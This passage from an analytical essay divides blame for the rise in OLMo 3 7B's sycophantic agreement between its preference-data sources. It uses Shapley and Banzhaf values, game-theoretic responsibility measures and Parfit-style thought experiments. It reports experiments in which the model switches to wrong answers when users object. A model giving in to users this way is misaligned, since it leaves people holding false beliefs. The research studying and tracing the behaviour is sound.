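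Schoenegger and Roth did not test which methods were right, and they warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose a method because it supports their claim, even after other methods had failed to support it. This could happen in a dispute between two data suppliers. A supplier whose documents share few words with a false answer would prefer a method based on shared words, while a supplier whose documents repeat the answer word for word would look for one based on gradients. Each could then use a ranking from a published method to blame the other.

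A court or regulator could make this harder by requiring both sides to agree on a method and a definition of the behaviour before anyone calculates a score. It could also ask for the model to be retrained without each supplier's data in turn, with several runs to allow for chance. This is affordable for a small model and a few thousand examples, but for a falsehood that a frontier model learned in pre-training, it would mean repeating one of the most expensive computations in the world a dozen times.

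## Two data sources in the OLMo 3 model and the Shapley value

Retraining a model without each supplier's data is far more practical with two suppliers than with thousands. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this for two data sources in OLMo 3 7B, the model that Paulo and colleagues trained on bad advice. The developers of OLMo 3 published its training data and copies of the model from each stage of training, so outsiders can repeat one stage with some of the data left out.

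### From 12% to 32%

To measure sycophantic agreement, Blank and colleagues took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly and followed each with 11 kinds of objection, such as "Are you sure?" and "That's wrong! Try again." The sycophantic agreement rate is the percentage of these exchanges in which the model switched to a wrong answer. A user who believed the new answer would hold a false belief, so switching is closer to deceptive output than most of what the bad-advice experiments measured. But the objections were scripted, and the questions were easy enough that all 49 models in the study could answer them.

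The rate was 12.5% after supervised fine-tuning, 31.6% after direct preference optimisation (DPO) and 33.0% after reinforcement learning. Nearly all of the rise therefore happened during DPO, which trains the model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. DPO makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

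The preference stage used two main sources of data:

- **Teacher pairs.** For 125,000 pairs, a strong model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen answer and a weak one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. The idea is that a model can learn from the difference in quality without anyone judging the answers.
- **Judged pairs.** For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 acted as a judge and picked the better and worse answers from a pool of 23 open models.

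Blank and colleagues trained a new model on each source alone, starting from the same fine-tuned model:

| Preference data | Sycophantic agreement rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| Judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| Teacher pairs only | 38.1% |
| Both | 31.6% |

The paper's main text gives 35% for the teacher pairs, but its detailed results give 38.1%. The stage also used 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. Some of these pairs came from the same two Qwen teachers, according to the developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025). The calculations below leave out all 10,000 because nobody measured their effect separately, but the last row includes whatever effect they had.

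### An average over all orders

The teacher pairs raised the rate by 25.6 points with no other preference data, but by only 10.5 when added to the judged pairs. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, accounts for this kind of dependence by averaging how much the outcome changes when each contributor joins a group, over every possible order of joining. The orders are imaginary, since the developers mixed the data together.

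Let N be the set of all n contributors, and v(S) the outcome with only the contributors in S. The Shapley value of contributor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the change when i joins S. The first is the fraction of orders in which the members of S, and nobody else, come before i.

The weighted rule for the GPT-4o update, in which feedback counts double and the threshold is 3, makes a simple example. There are six orders, and in each of them one change takes the total to 3:

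| Order | Change that makes the model sycophantic |
|---|---|
| Feedback, memory, data | Memory |
| Feedback, data, memory | Data |
| Memory, feedback, data | Feedback |
| Data, feedback, memory | Feedback |
| Memory, data, feedback | Feedback |
| Data, memory, feedback | Feedback |

Feedback's Shapley value is therefore 4/6, or 2/3, and memory and data get 1/6 each. Braham and van Hees's index, which counts sets instead of orders, gave 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

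With two sources of data there are only two orders, so each source's share is the average of its effect when it comes first and its effect when it comes last:

| | Effect if first | Effect if last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher pairs | +25.6 | +10.5 | +18.05 |
| Judged pairs | +8.6 | −6.5 | +1.05 |
| Total | +34.2 | +4.0 | +19.1 |

Only the last column adds up to the actual rise of 19.1 points. The middle column gives the but-for effects.

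The judged pairs raised the rate by themselves but lowered it when added to the teacher pairs, probably because they diluted the teacher pairs' effect. When Blank and colleagues tested the two teachers, Qwen3-32B gave in to 13.6% of objections and Qwen3-0.6B to only 0.6%, so the teacher pairs consistently favoured the more sycophantic model. The judged pairs drew on many models, so the contrast varied from pair to pair. Mixing the sources in equal numbers gave a rate of 31.6%, close to the average of their separate rates, 29.6%.

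The judged pairs' share is too small to trust. Each of the four rates has a weight of one half in the calculation, so an error of 2.1 points in any one of them could reduce that share to zero. Blank and colleagues estimate the sampling error at about one point either way, but this excludes differences between training runs. If the teacher pairs' rate were actually 35%, their share would be 16.5 points and the judged pairs' share would be 2.6. In all of these cases, the teacher pairs account for most of the rise.

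### Who chose the teachers?

Whoever supplied the teachers' answers could argue that the answers did no harm until somebody decided which to prefer. Blank and colleagues trained another model on the same pairs with the labels reversed, so that the weak model's answers were preferred. The new model's sycophantic agreement rate was 0.6%.

This makes it possible to divide the effect of the teacher pairs between the answers and the labels. If the labels come first, they have no effect without answers, so the rate stays at 12.5%, and adding the answers then raises it by 25.6 points. If the answers come first, with reversed labels, they lower the rate by 11.9 points, and correcting the labels then raises it by 37.5 points. The Shapley value averages each contribution over the two orders, so the answers get 6.85 points of the 25.6-point rise and the labels get 18.75.

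The choice of the weak teacher mattered more than that of the strong one, as a comparison of four of the study's models suggests:

| Strong teacher (chosen answers) | Weak teacher (rejected answers) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-4B | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-0.6B | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 38.1% |

The rate rises by 13.6 points between the first row and the last. Using Qwen3-32B instead of Qwen3-14B adds 3.45 of these points. Using Qwen3-0.6B, which almost never gave in to objections, instead of Qwen3-4B adds the other 10.15, three-quarters of the increase. This makes sense because DPO trains a model towards the chosen answers and away from the rejected ones. Across the models that Blank and colleagues trained with different teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the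 new models' rates.

Other habits can spread in the same way. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, consider a habit that should have nothing to do with which answer is better, such as using bullet points. If it appears in a proportion p of the strong teacher's answers and q of the weak teacher's, someone who looked only at that habit could identify the chosen answer with accuracy

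1/2 + |p − q|/2.

If the strong teacher uses bullet points 80% of the time and the weak one 20%, guessing which teacher wrote an answer from bullet points alone is 80% accurate. A model in training can exploit the same shortcut, and collecting more pairs from the same two teachers doesn't remove it. A larger pool of teachers weakens it, because the teacher that favors bullet points no longer writes all the chosen answers.

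The decision to rely on one pair of teachers is therefore a contribution separate from that of any single answer. An experiment on another open model supports this. The developers of Tülu 3 8B used only judged pairs, and the model's sycophantic agreement rate fell from 11.4% to 7.0% in the preference stage. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but took the answers from the two Qwen teachers, the rate rose to 27.0%.

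### Splitting a source, adding a contributor, moving the baseline

Suppose two firms had supplied the teacher pairs, one 50,000 and the other 75,000. Blank and colleagues trained models on random samples of these sizes and measured rates of 27.3% and 31.1%. Nobody measured the rate for either sample combined with the judged pairs. If the combined rate rose linearly from 21.1% with no teacher pairs to 31.6% with all 125,000, it would be 25.3% with the first firm's pairs and 27.4% with the second's.

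The two firms would then get 8.2 and 11.15 points, and the judged pairs −0.25. Before the split, the teacher pairs had 18.05 and the judged pairs 1.05. The supplier of the judged pairs would go from a small share of the blame to a small credit, even though the training data and the finished model are the same. The judged pairs come first in half of the orders when there are two contributors but in only a third when there are three, so the average gives more weight to cases where they dilute the teacher pairs.

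Adding a contributor can have a larger effect. Neither source would have changed the model if the developers hadn't decided to train on preference pairs. Counting that decision as a third contributor gives it 12.07 points, the teacher pairs 7.77 and the judged pairs −0.73. The supplier of the teacher pairs could therefore cut its share by more than half by getting the developers' decision counted. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility doesn't have this weakness.

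The division also depends on the alternative used for comparison. The calculation for answers and labels used reversed labels as the alternative, which no developer would want. Reversing the labels also cut the model's score on a test of general knowledge from 57.7% to 39.3%, partly because many of its answers exceeded the test's length limit. A more realistic alternative was to replace Qwen3-0.6B with Qwen3-14B as the weak teacher, which gave a sycophantic agreement rate of 15.8% and a knowledge score of 56.7%. Against this baseline, the decision to use teacher pairs at all gets 14.45 points and the choice of weak teacher gets 11.15, whereas the choice of labels got 18.75 against the reversed-label baseline.

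The result also depends on how the objections are worded. Blank and colleagues also tried six objections that named a particular wrong answer, such as claiming that an expert was sure of it. The model gave in to 97.5% of these before the preference stage and 96.7% after it, so for these objections there was no rise to divide. If all 17 objections count equally, the rise is 12.1 points, of which the teacher pairs get 11.85 and the judged pairs 0.25.

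As with influence scores, the parties would have to agree on all these choices before anyone calculated the shares.

### More contributors than anyone can test

Dividing an effect among n sources requires 2ⁿ models, one for each possible combination of sources, so two sources require four models and three require eight. Dividing the judged pairs' effect among the 23 models in the pool would require training more than eight million models. Dividing the teacher pairs' effect among the 125,000 individual pairs would require a number of models with more than 37,000 digits.

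The usual solution is to sample orders at random. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) uses 64 random orders and reuses the saved result whenever a combination comes up again. For 23 sources, this would need at most 1,410 models instead of eight million. That is still a lot of training, so the method measures the effects on a small stand-in model. But the bad-advice experiments showed that an example can have quite different effects on different models, which matters more in a dispute over blame than in setting a price.

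*Data Shapley* (2019), by Ghorbani and Zou, introduced this approach to machine learning. It treats training examples, or whole sources, as contributors to a model's performance. Ghorbani and Zou argued that the simplest alternative, removing one source and measuring how much worse the model becomes, does not satisfy the conditions for a fair valuation. To divide blame, we replace the model's performance with how often it does something wrong.

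Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation needed. *Data Selection for Fine-tuning Large Language Models Using Transferred Shapley Values* (2023) trains a simple classifier on the large model's internal representations and calculates Shapley values for the classifier instead. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the idea to preference training and to whole sources, so it is the closest in purpose to the division of OLMo 3's data. According to *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, current methods either approximate the values efficiently or use a score that requires no training. One of the methods it covers uses a language model to estimate how valuable an example is. Such an estimate may be good enough for choosing data, but it would be weak evidence against a supplier.

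There is also some doubt about how useful the values are for choosing data. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) reports that its own method did substantially better than picking the examples with the highest Shapley values. This doesn't directly count against using the values to divide blame, because finding the best set of examples is a different task from dividing the effect of a set already used.

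When there are very many sources, a shortcut may be available. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, prove that the value of one source among I is then close to

(m/m̄) × c × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(I − 1))/I.

Here m is the size of the source, m̄ is the average size, and c measures how far the source differs from typical data in ways that affect the outcome. The proof assumes that the outcome depends smoothly on the overall data mixture and that the other sources are drawn at random from one population. Going from 10 sources to 100 reduces the last factor from about 0.28 to 0.05, so a source's value falls by about 82%, a little less than the 90% one might expect.

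If a source is typical, c is zero and only a smaller remainder is left. This could be a problem when dividing blame, because if nearly all suppliers in an industry sold equally misleading data, none would stand out and each would be assigned only a tiny share of a large harm.

Banzhaf values average a contributor's effect by giving equal weight to every combination of the other contributors, whereas Shapley values give equal weight to every order in which contributors can be added. Wang and Jia adapted Banzhaf values to training data in 2023. *Local Shapley* (2026) cites their paper and a 2025 method for estimating Shapley values from a single training run. With two contributors, the Banzhaf and Shapley values are the same. With the developers' decision as a third contributor, the Banzhaf values are 13.3 points for the decision, 9.0 for the teacher pairs and 0.5 for the judged pairs. They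 add up to 22.9, which is more than the total rise. The judged pairs have a positive Banzhaf value but a negative Shapley value, so whether their supplier is found to have made things worse depends on the method used.

### Responsibility in games

Unlike data sources, the people who supply and use them make choices. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, treat an event as the result of a game and ask which groups of players could have prevented it. In their version of the prisoner example, the prisoner dies if guard 3 shoots him, or if guard 1 loads a gun and guard 2 fires it. He is sure to survive only if guard 3 and at least one of the other guards hold back. The weighted rule has the same structure, with feedback in the place of guard 3, so the Shapley values are again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

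Those figures describe how much power each guard has before anyone acts. Suppose guard 1 then loads the gun, guard 2 doesn't fire, and guard 3, who has seen all this, shoots the prisoner. Baier and colleagues' second measure accounts for what each player knew during the game. It assigns all the responsibility to guard 3, because he knew he could save the prisoner. A third measure applies the but-for test to groups, regardless of what anyone knew. If guard 3 shot only to finish what guard 1 had started, this measure assigns half the responsibility to each of guards 1 and 3.

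The same distinction could apply to a developer who measures a model's sycophancy, sees that it has more than doubled, and releases the model anyway. Whatever share of the increase each supplier caused, only the developer could have prevented the release, and it knew about the increase.

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the approach to outcomes that depend partly on chance. In their example, two self-driving cars crash at a snowy junction because neither brakes. If both had braked, car 1 would still have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and car 2 with probability 0.6, so the probability of a crash would have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Mu and Najib therefore divide only the remaining 0.88.

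To find v(S), they assume that the cars in S do what they actually did and the others do their best to avoid a crash. The probability is 0.6 if only car 1 fails to brake, and 0.2 if only car 2 does. The shares are

car 1: ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64

car 2: ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24.

Car 1 gets the larger share because it was better able to stop. In *Who is Responsible?*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) apply a similar calculation to simulations of three accident scenarios from the US road-safety agency. Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility.

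Their baseline, the lowest probability that anyone could have achieved, would be hard to use for OLMo 3. Of the models that Blank and colleagues trained, the one with the lowest sycophantic agreement rate (0.2%) had learned to prefer Qwen3-0.6B's answers to Qwen3-14B's, and it scored only 27.9% on the test of general knowledge. If 0.2% were the baseline, there would be more than 31 points to divide instead of 19, but most of the extra blame would be for not using training that ruins the model.

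### Are the axioms right for blame?

Friedenberg and Halpern address that problem by taking costs into account. They first calculate how blameworthy a group is, by applying Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure to the ways in which its members could have coordinated. Then they divide the group's blame among its members in a way that satisfies three axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the members' shares add up to the blame of the whole group.
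- **Symmetry:** the shares do not depend on the members' names, so two people in exactly the same position get the same share.
- **Strong monotonicity:** if someone adds at least as much to the blame of every possible group in one situation as in another, their share is at least as large in the first situation.

Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies all three axioms. Anyone who accepts the axioms and agrees on who the contributors are and how much blame each group of them carries must therefore accept the shares.

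Efficiency makes each share depend on the number of people involved. In Friedenberg and Halpern's example, 100 fishermen all overfished. If they could easily have coordinated, the group's degree of blameworthiness is close to 1, and fishermen with the same beliefs and costs get about 1/100 each. With 200 fishermen, each would get about 1/200, even though none of them would have behaved any better.

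The philosopher David Cooper doubted that a group's responsibility can always be divided. He compared it to a stew, whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine rather than from a fixed amount that each contributes. The OLMo 3 results are somewhat similar. Separately, the two sources raised the rate by 25.6 and 8.6 points, a total of 34.2, but together they raised it by only 19.1. The Shapley value deducts half of the 15.1-point difference from each source, which leaves the judged pairs with 1.05 points. This equal split comes from the Shapley value's axioms, and nothing in the experiments supports it over any other split.

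A negative share is especially hard to interpret as blame. The supplier of the judged pairs, like the supplier of mildly bad advice, diluted a worse source by accident. Friedenberg and Halpern avoid negative shares by requiring that a group be at least as blameworthy as any smaller group within it, because the larger group could have done whatever the smaller one could.

For OLMo 3, this means measuring how far each group of suppliers could have lowered the rate by withholding data. If we ignore costs, the supplier of the teacher pairs could have lowered it by 10.5 points, the supplier of the judged pairs not at all, and both together by 19.1. Their shares are then 14.8 and 4.3 points, respectively. The supplier of the judged pairs no longer gets credit for diluting the other source, and its share is four times as large as before. This seems closer to what blame requires, but it still assumes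 that the suppliers knew what withholding their data would do.

In Friedenberg and Halpern's account, a person's degree of blameworthiness depends partly on her beliefs and on how hard it would have been to act differently. In another example, a committee of seven fails to pass a bill that everyone thinks should pass. Two members who voted against it have the same beliefs about the others, but one would have found it easier to change her vote. That member's degree of blameworthiness is 0.120, and the other's is 0.073. Even a member who voted for the bill can have a degree of 0.022, because she could have put pressure on the others.

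Each of these figures uses the beliefs and costs of the person it describes. The Shapley value's efficiency property guarantees that shares add up to the group's blame only when they are all calculated from the same beliefs and costs. Shares calculated from each person's own beliefs and costs may reflect what that person knew, but they need not add up to any single figure for the group's blame. If a court imposes one set of beliefs and costs on everyone, the shares add up but no longer distinguish someone who knew the danger from someone who did not. Friedenberg and Halpern leave this choice open. They also leave out how far each person departed from accepted standards of conduct, which courts may take into account.

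Symmetry has a harsher effect for data sources because v(S) is only a measured rate. Suppose two suppliers provide equally damaging preference pairs. One chose the teachers to make models give in to users, and the other had no reason to suspect that its pairs would do so. Their data have the same effect in every combination, so the Shapley value gives the suppliers equal shares.

The developers of OLMo 3 were somewhere between these two. *Olmo 3* explains that they noticed the larger teacher wrote longer answers, which would bias the model, so they limited the difference in length to 100 tokens in part of the data. They therefore knew that teacher pairs could pass on an unwanted habit. But their report came out in December 2025, eight months before Blank and colleagues showed that sycophancy could spread in the same way through pairs that looked harmless. Whether the developers should have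 tested for it is a question about reasonable care, and the answer would not change the 18.05 points given to the teacher pairs.

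## Parfit's harmless torturers and training data that looks neutral

The 125,000 teacher pairs caused most of the rise in OLMo 3's sycophantic agreement, but leaving out any one of them would have made no measurable difference. Someone who wrote or labelled a single pair could therefore say that it did no harm. Since the 1970s, philosophers have tested this excuse on invented cases in which each person's act is too small to notice but the combined result is serious.

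### Beans, switches and pints of water

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined 100 bandits raiding a village. On the first raid, each bandit eats one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 baked beans. On the second, each takes one bean from each of the 100 plates. The villagers go hungry again, but one bean is below the discrimination threshold, the smallest difference a person can detect. Glover writes that the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013).

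Glover thought the bandits were wrong. Under his Principle of Divisibility, which Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) summarises, a harm too small to notice counts as a fraction of a larger unit of harm instead of as zero. Together the bandits take 10,000 beans, so each is responsible for 100, or one lunch, as on the first raid.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) described a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. In the "bad old days", each torturer turned a switch a thousand times on a machine attached to one victim. No single turn made a noticeable difference, but together they caused severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, yet no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit's "drops of water" case raises the same puzzle about a benefit. A thousand people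 can each pour a pint of water into a cart, and the water will be divided equally among a thousand men suffering from thirst. Each pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint, too little for him to notice.

Parfit rejected dividing the total benefit among the contributors. Suppose four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred miners. Five people are available, and one of them could instead go elsewhere and save ten other lives alone. That person should save the ten, because the other four can save the miners without help. But if all five stand on the platform and share the credit equally, each is credited with saving 20 lives, so joining the others looks better than saving ten. The Shapley value also gives each of the five 20 lives, so Parfit's objection applies to using Shapley shares to decide what to do, though it has less force against using them afterwards to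 divide a bill.

His own starting point was a version of the but-for test: an act harms someone only if that person would have suffered less without it. On this view, when two people shoot a victim and either shot would have killed him, neither harms him. Parfit concluded that an act which harms nobody can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. The relevant group is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, so bystanders don't belong to it. (Parfit's example of a bystander is Fred Astaire.)

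Parfit argued that each torturer acts wrongly if he knows that the victims suffer when enough torturers press their buttons, and believes that enough of them will. He thought each then acts just as wrongly as in the bad old days. His view differs sharply from Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which shrinks as the number of unnecessary contributors grows.

Parfit also believed that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. Suppose first that it can't, and second that if a pain is at least as bad after each step as before it, it ends at least as bad as it began. Then a man who already has a tenth of a pint of water would get no relief from the other nine-tenths, because no single thousandth of a pint would help him. That conclusion is false, so one of the two assumptions must be false, and Parfit rejected the first. He argued that someone who rejected the second instead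 would still have to condemn the torturers, because acts that don't make any pain worse separately could make it worse together.

Another case shows why Parfit nevertheless based his argument on what the torturers do together. One morning only one torturer comes to work. The victims are already in pain from natural causes, about as much as 500 turns of the switch would produce, and the torturer presses his button once. He knows that no victim will notice the difference and that he belongs to no group that is hurting them. Parfit was inclined to think the torturer acted wrongly, but he knew many people who disagreed, so he preferred an argument that didn't depend on the answer. He later changed his mind about that argument, writing in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), that "we never need to appeal to these effects" of what groups do.

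### Whether one switch must make a difference

If a group ought to have acted differently, it doesn't obviously follow that any particular member should have. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, raises this problem and looks for an explanation in the effects of each person's own act. He begins with a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases have no effect on the next order, but one in 25 causes the butcher to order another crate. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens the shop will sell that day has a 1/25 chance of causing an order for 25 more, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is

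1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken.

More generally, if one of n acts triggers a harm B, and nobody knows which, each act has an expected harm of B/n. This equals Glover's share, but Kagan derives it from the chance that the act makes a difference, so it can change with what someone knows. If the customer knows that the shop will sell exactly 66 other chickens, buying the 67th can't trigger an order, so the expected harm is zero, though Glover's share would stay the same.

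The torture machine looks different because no switch seems to trigger anything, but Kagan argues that at least one must. If asked, the victim will deny being in pain when no switches are on and report terrible pain when all thousand are. If every state felt exactly like the one before, the victim's answer would never change. Some switch must therefore change how the victim feels, even if comparing the two neighbouring states directly wouldn't reveal it. For example, having 66 switches on might feel the same as having none on, while having 67 on does not. Since nobody knows which switches matter, everyone who flips one risks causing pain.

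Barnett's *No Free Lunch* explains a 2011 reply by the philosopher Julia Nefsky, who argued that this argument fails on either of two readings. If it relies only on what the victim feels, it resembles the puzzle of the heap. Similar reasoning would prove that pulling out one hair can make a man bald, which many philosophers deny. If it relies on what the victim reports, it works only if a change in the report always reflects a change in the pain. But a victim who is unsure how to describe a sensation might answer differently without feeling anything different.

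Barnett accepts that the existing arguments are open to these objections and offers one that avoids both. In the example, a staircase has 10,000 steps, with a canteen and a thirsty traveller on each. The canteen on the first step holds one drop of water, the second holds two, and so on up to 10,000 drops, or a pint. Before anyone drinks, the traveller at the bottom suggests that she go to the top and everyone else move down a step. If one drop never affects anyone's thirst, the others lose nothing and she gains almost a pint, so the move reduces the total suffering. But there is still one traveller on each step, so if the travellers are all alike, the total can't have changed. A single drop must therefore sometimes affect someone's thirst.

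This argument is better than Kagan's because it relies on neither the victim's reports nor a long chain of comparisons. It also suggests an estimate of a drop's average effect, since the small losses of 9,999 travellers must together cancel one traveller's large gain. Each of them therefore loses, on average, 1/9,999 of that gain. A person who adds a drop without knowing which step it will affect can use that average as the drop's expected effect.

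However, equal amounts of suffering may not matter equally. Barnett discusses the view that giving a full pint to one person matters more than giving a drop to each of 10,000, even if both relieve the same total suffering. If this view is right, a person who spreads harm very thinly might deserve somewhat less blame than one who causes the same total harm to a single victim.

### Unsold T-shirts

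The staircase shows that a small contribution can matter, but not that the chance of mattering is large enough in any particular case to justify Kagan's calculation. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, describes Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000 of them. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the following month, so a single customer could in principle trigger 5,000 extra shirts. But a customer who knows Richard's sales history knows that the chance of this is far below 1 in 5,000. The expected number of extra shirts from one purchase is therefore close to zero, even though Richard prints more than one shirt for each one he sells.

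Kagan's calculation is right for someone who has no idea how close the total is to a threshold. Budolfson argues that people often know more, because real supply chains have buffers. For example, a shop throws away some of its meat every week, which can absorb one customer's decision before it affects a farm. The expected effect of a single act can then be far smaller than the average effect of all such acts.

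*When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020) offers a good reply to the moral conclusion, if not to the arithmetic. It argues that the best reasons for thinking one person needn't bother are equally reasons for thinking the whole group needn't bother. If using up Richard's surplus would take an unrealistic number of customers, asking them all to stop buying would also achieve little. The philosopher Alastair Norcross also defends the expected-effect calculation against such attacks, including when it is applied to eating meat.

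Budolfson's objection still matters for dividing blame after the event, because we cannot find the effect of one contribution simply by dividing the total effect by the number of contributors. We have to know how the contributions combine and how close the total was to a point where one more would matter. A supplier who adds documents to a training set that already contains twice as many as it needs may be in the same position as one of Richard's customers.

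### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that an act can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it, although not every causal contribution helps. A person who adds a pint of water makes progress towards relieving the men's thirst, even if no single pint changes how anyone feels.

The difficulty is to distinguish this from adding something useless. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, considers two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. One passer-by has a $5 note, another has a $10 note, and a third has a quarter. The two notes buy three bars. Adding the quarter would put more money in the machine but couldn't buy another bar. Nefsky uses the case against the philosophers Wieland and van Oeveren, who hold that simply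 adding to the quantity that produces the result makes someone a participant in a morally important way. The NESS test supports her, since the quarter isn't a necessary part of any set of contributions sufficient for any number of bars.

Nefsky also distinguishes open cases, in which the outcome still depends on what people do, from closed ones, in which it is already settled. If a machine is certain to fill the water cart whatever anyone does, there is much less reason to add a pint. The distinction seems right, but it doesn't fully explain what it means for someone to help when their own contribution can't change the outcome. Fanciullo criticises the account in *What Is the Point of Helping?*. Its defenders need to explain why progress towards relief matters if the men would have suffered no more in the end without it.

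An act with an imperceptible effect is different from an act with no effect. A drop of water that slightly relieves thirst has an effect, even if the drinker can't detect it. The quarter has no effect on the number of bars, and a pint poured into a full cart overflows. *Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* distinguishes very small contributions from imperceptible ones, and both from those that make no difference because the outcome is overdetermined. It argues that how small an effect is may affect how much blame someone deserves, but is irrelevant to whether complicity requires being a cause.

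### Pairs with nothing wrong in them

The preference pairs used to train OLMo 3 were harder to recognise as harmful than the torturers' switches. Blank and colleagues first searched for pairs that openly taught the model to give in to a user's objections. Only 4% of the preference data consisted of longer conversations, in which a user could object to an earlier answer. Keyword searches narrowed these to 257 possible examples, and a language model identified 11 in which the user raised a factual correction. Usually the user asked the model to add facts it had missed. Both the chosen and the rejected answers did as the user asked, and none of the 11 examples showed sycophantic agreement.

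The other pairs might have had a more general preference for agreeing with users spread among them. To test this, Blank and colleagues had the model Sonnet 5 rate how strongly each answer endorsed the user's view, without knowing which answer had been chosen. It found agreement in 5.93% of chosen answers and 6.41% of rejected ones. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen answer only 10.6% of the time. Someone who read these pairs one at a time would reasonably conclude that they taught a model to correct its users.

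Blank and colleagues then tried to find the responsible pairs with a method that Xiao and Aranguri had published earlier in 2026. It works in three steps:

1. Record the model's internal activations as it answers the test questions before and after preference training. The average difference represents the change in behaviour.
2. For each training pair, subtract the activations for the rejected answer from those for the chosen answer, using the model from before preference training.
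3. Rank the pairs by how closely their differences point in the same direction as the change in behaviour, and remove the highest-ranked pairs before training again.

In the original experiments, removing 30,000 pairs had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour. Removing as many as 60,000 pairs from OLMo 3's data did not reduce sycophantic agreement.

A second method scored each pair by how much an instruction to yield to social pressure favoured the chosen answer over the rejected one. With OLMo 3's usual training settings, a model trained on the 25,000 highest-scoring teacher pairs was no more sycophantic than one trained on 25,000 random pairs. With the settings recommended for the scoring method, the difference was below three points. Leaving out the highest-scoring pairs did not solve the problem either. The method did work on a different collection of preference data, so its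 failure here wasn't simply due to a flaw in the method.

Still, two unsuccessful searches can't prove that the cause was spread evenly. Attribution methods sometimes fail to find examples that researchers have planted themselves, as Nautiyal's experiment showed. The better evidence comes from training on random samples of the teacher pairs:

| Teacher pairs | Sycophantic agreement rate | Average rise per 1,000 added pairs |
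|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | – |
| 10,000 | 14.3% | 0.18 points |
| 20,000 | 17.9% | 0.36 points |
| 50,000 | 27.3% | 0.31 points |
| 75,000 | 31.1% | 0.15 points |
| 100,000 | 33.0% | 0.08 points |
| 125,000 | 38.1% | 0.20 points |

This table alone doesn't show that every pair mattered, because even if only a few thousand pairs had been responsible, a random sample would have contained its share of them. But both searches would have had to miss those few thousand. Together, the results make a widely spread cause much more likely than a small number of bad pairs.

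At least 75,000 teacher pairs were needed to reach roughly the 31.6% rate of the released model. Blank and colleagues conclude that developers could remove over 70% of the preference data set without affecting the behaviour, since 75,000 is 29% of its 260,000 pairs. This doesn't apply to just any 70%, because the reduced data set would contain only teacher pairs, without the judged pairs that diluted their effect. Removing the teacher pairs instead had cut the rate substantially, though they were less than half of the data. In this case, a record of which models had written the answers was more useful for finding the cause than a score for each pair.

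### One pair out of 125,000

By the but-for test, no single pair is responsible for making the model noticeably more sycophantic. What the other measures imply depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose first that the pairs were interchangeable, that the model became sycophantic only if it trained on at least 75,000 of them, and that all 125,000 were present. The measures would give these results:

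| Measure | Result for each pair |
|---|---|
| But-for test | not a cause |
| NESS test | a cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/50,001 |
| Shapley value | 1/125,000 of the rise |
| Effect of removing only that pair | zero |

There would be 50,000 more pairs than needed, a buffer as reliable as Richard's unsold T-shirts. Someone who knew this and added one more pair could truthfully say that the extra pair's expected effect was zero.

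The measured curve doesn't look like that. The rate had already risen by 1.8 points with 10,000 pairs, which is more than the sampling error, and it kept rising after 75,000. That is just the point at which it came close to the released model's rate. Averaged over all 125,000, each pair added about 0.0002 percentage points, or one extra wrong answer for every 490,000 objections. In a test of 11,000 exchanges, that would be about 0.02 extra wrong answers, far too few to detect. If users of a model raised 50 million similar objections, each pair would add about 100 wrong answers. With the judged pairs in the mixture, the average effect was smaller, and each pair would add about 40.

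These averages don't establish the effect of any particular pair. Some pairs may have had no effect, and others may have made the model less sycophantic. Each point on the curve comes from a single trained model, so the slower rise between 75,000 and 100,000 pairs may be chance. A flat stretch of a few hundred pairs wouldn't show up at this scale, but the results make a long flat stretch followed by a sudden jump unlikely.

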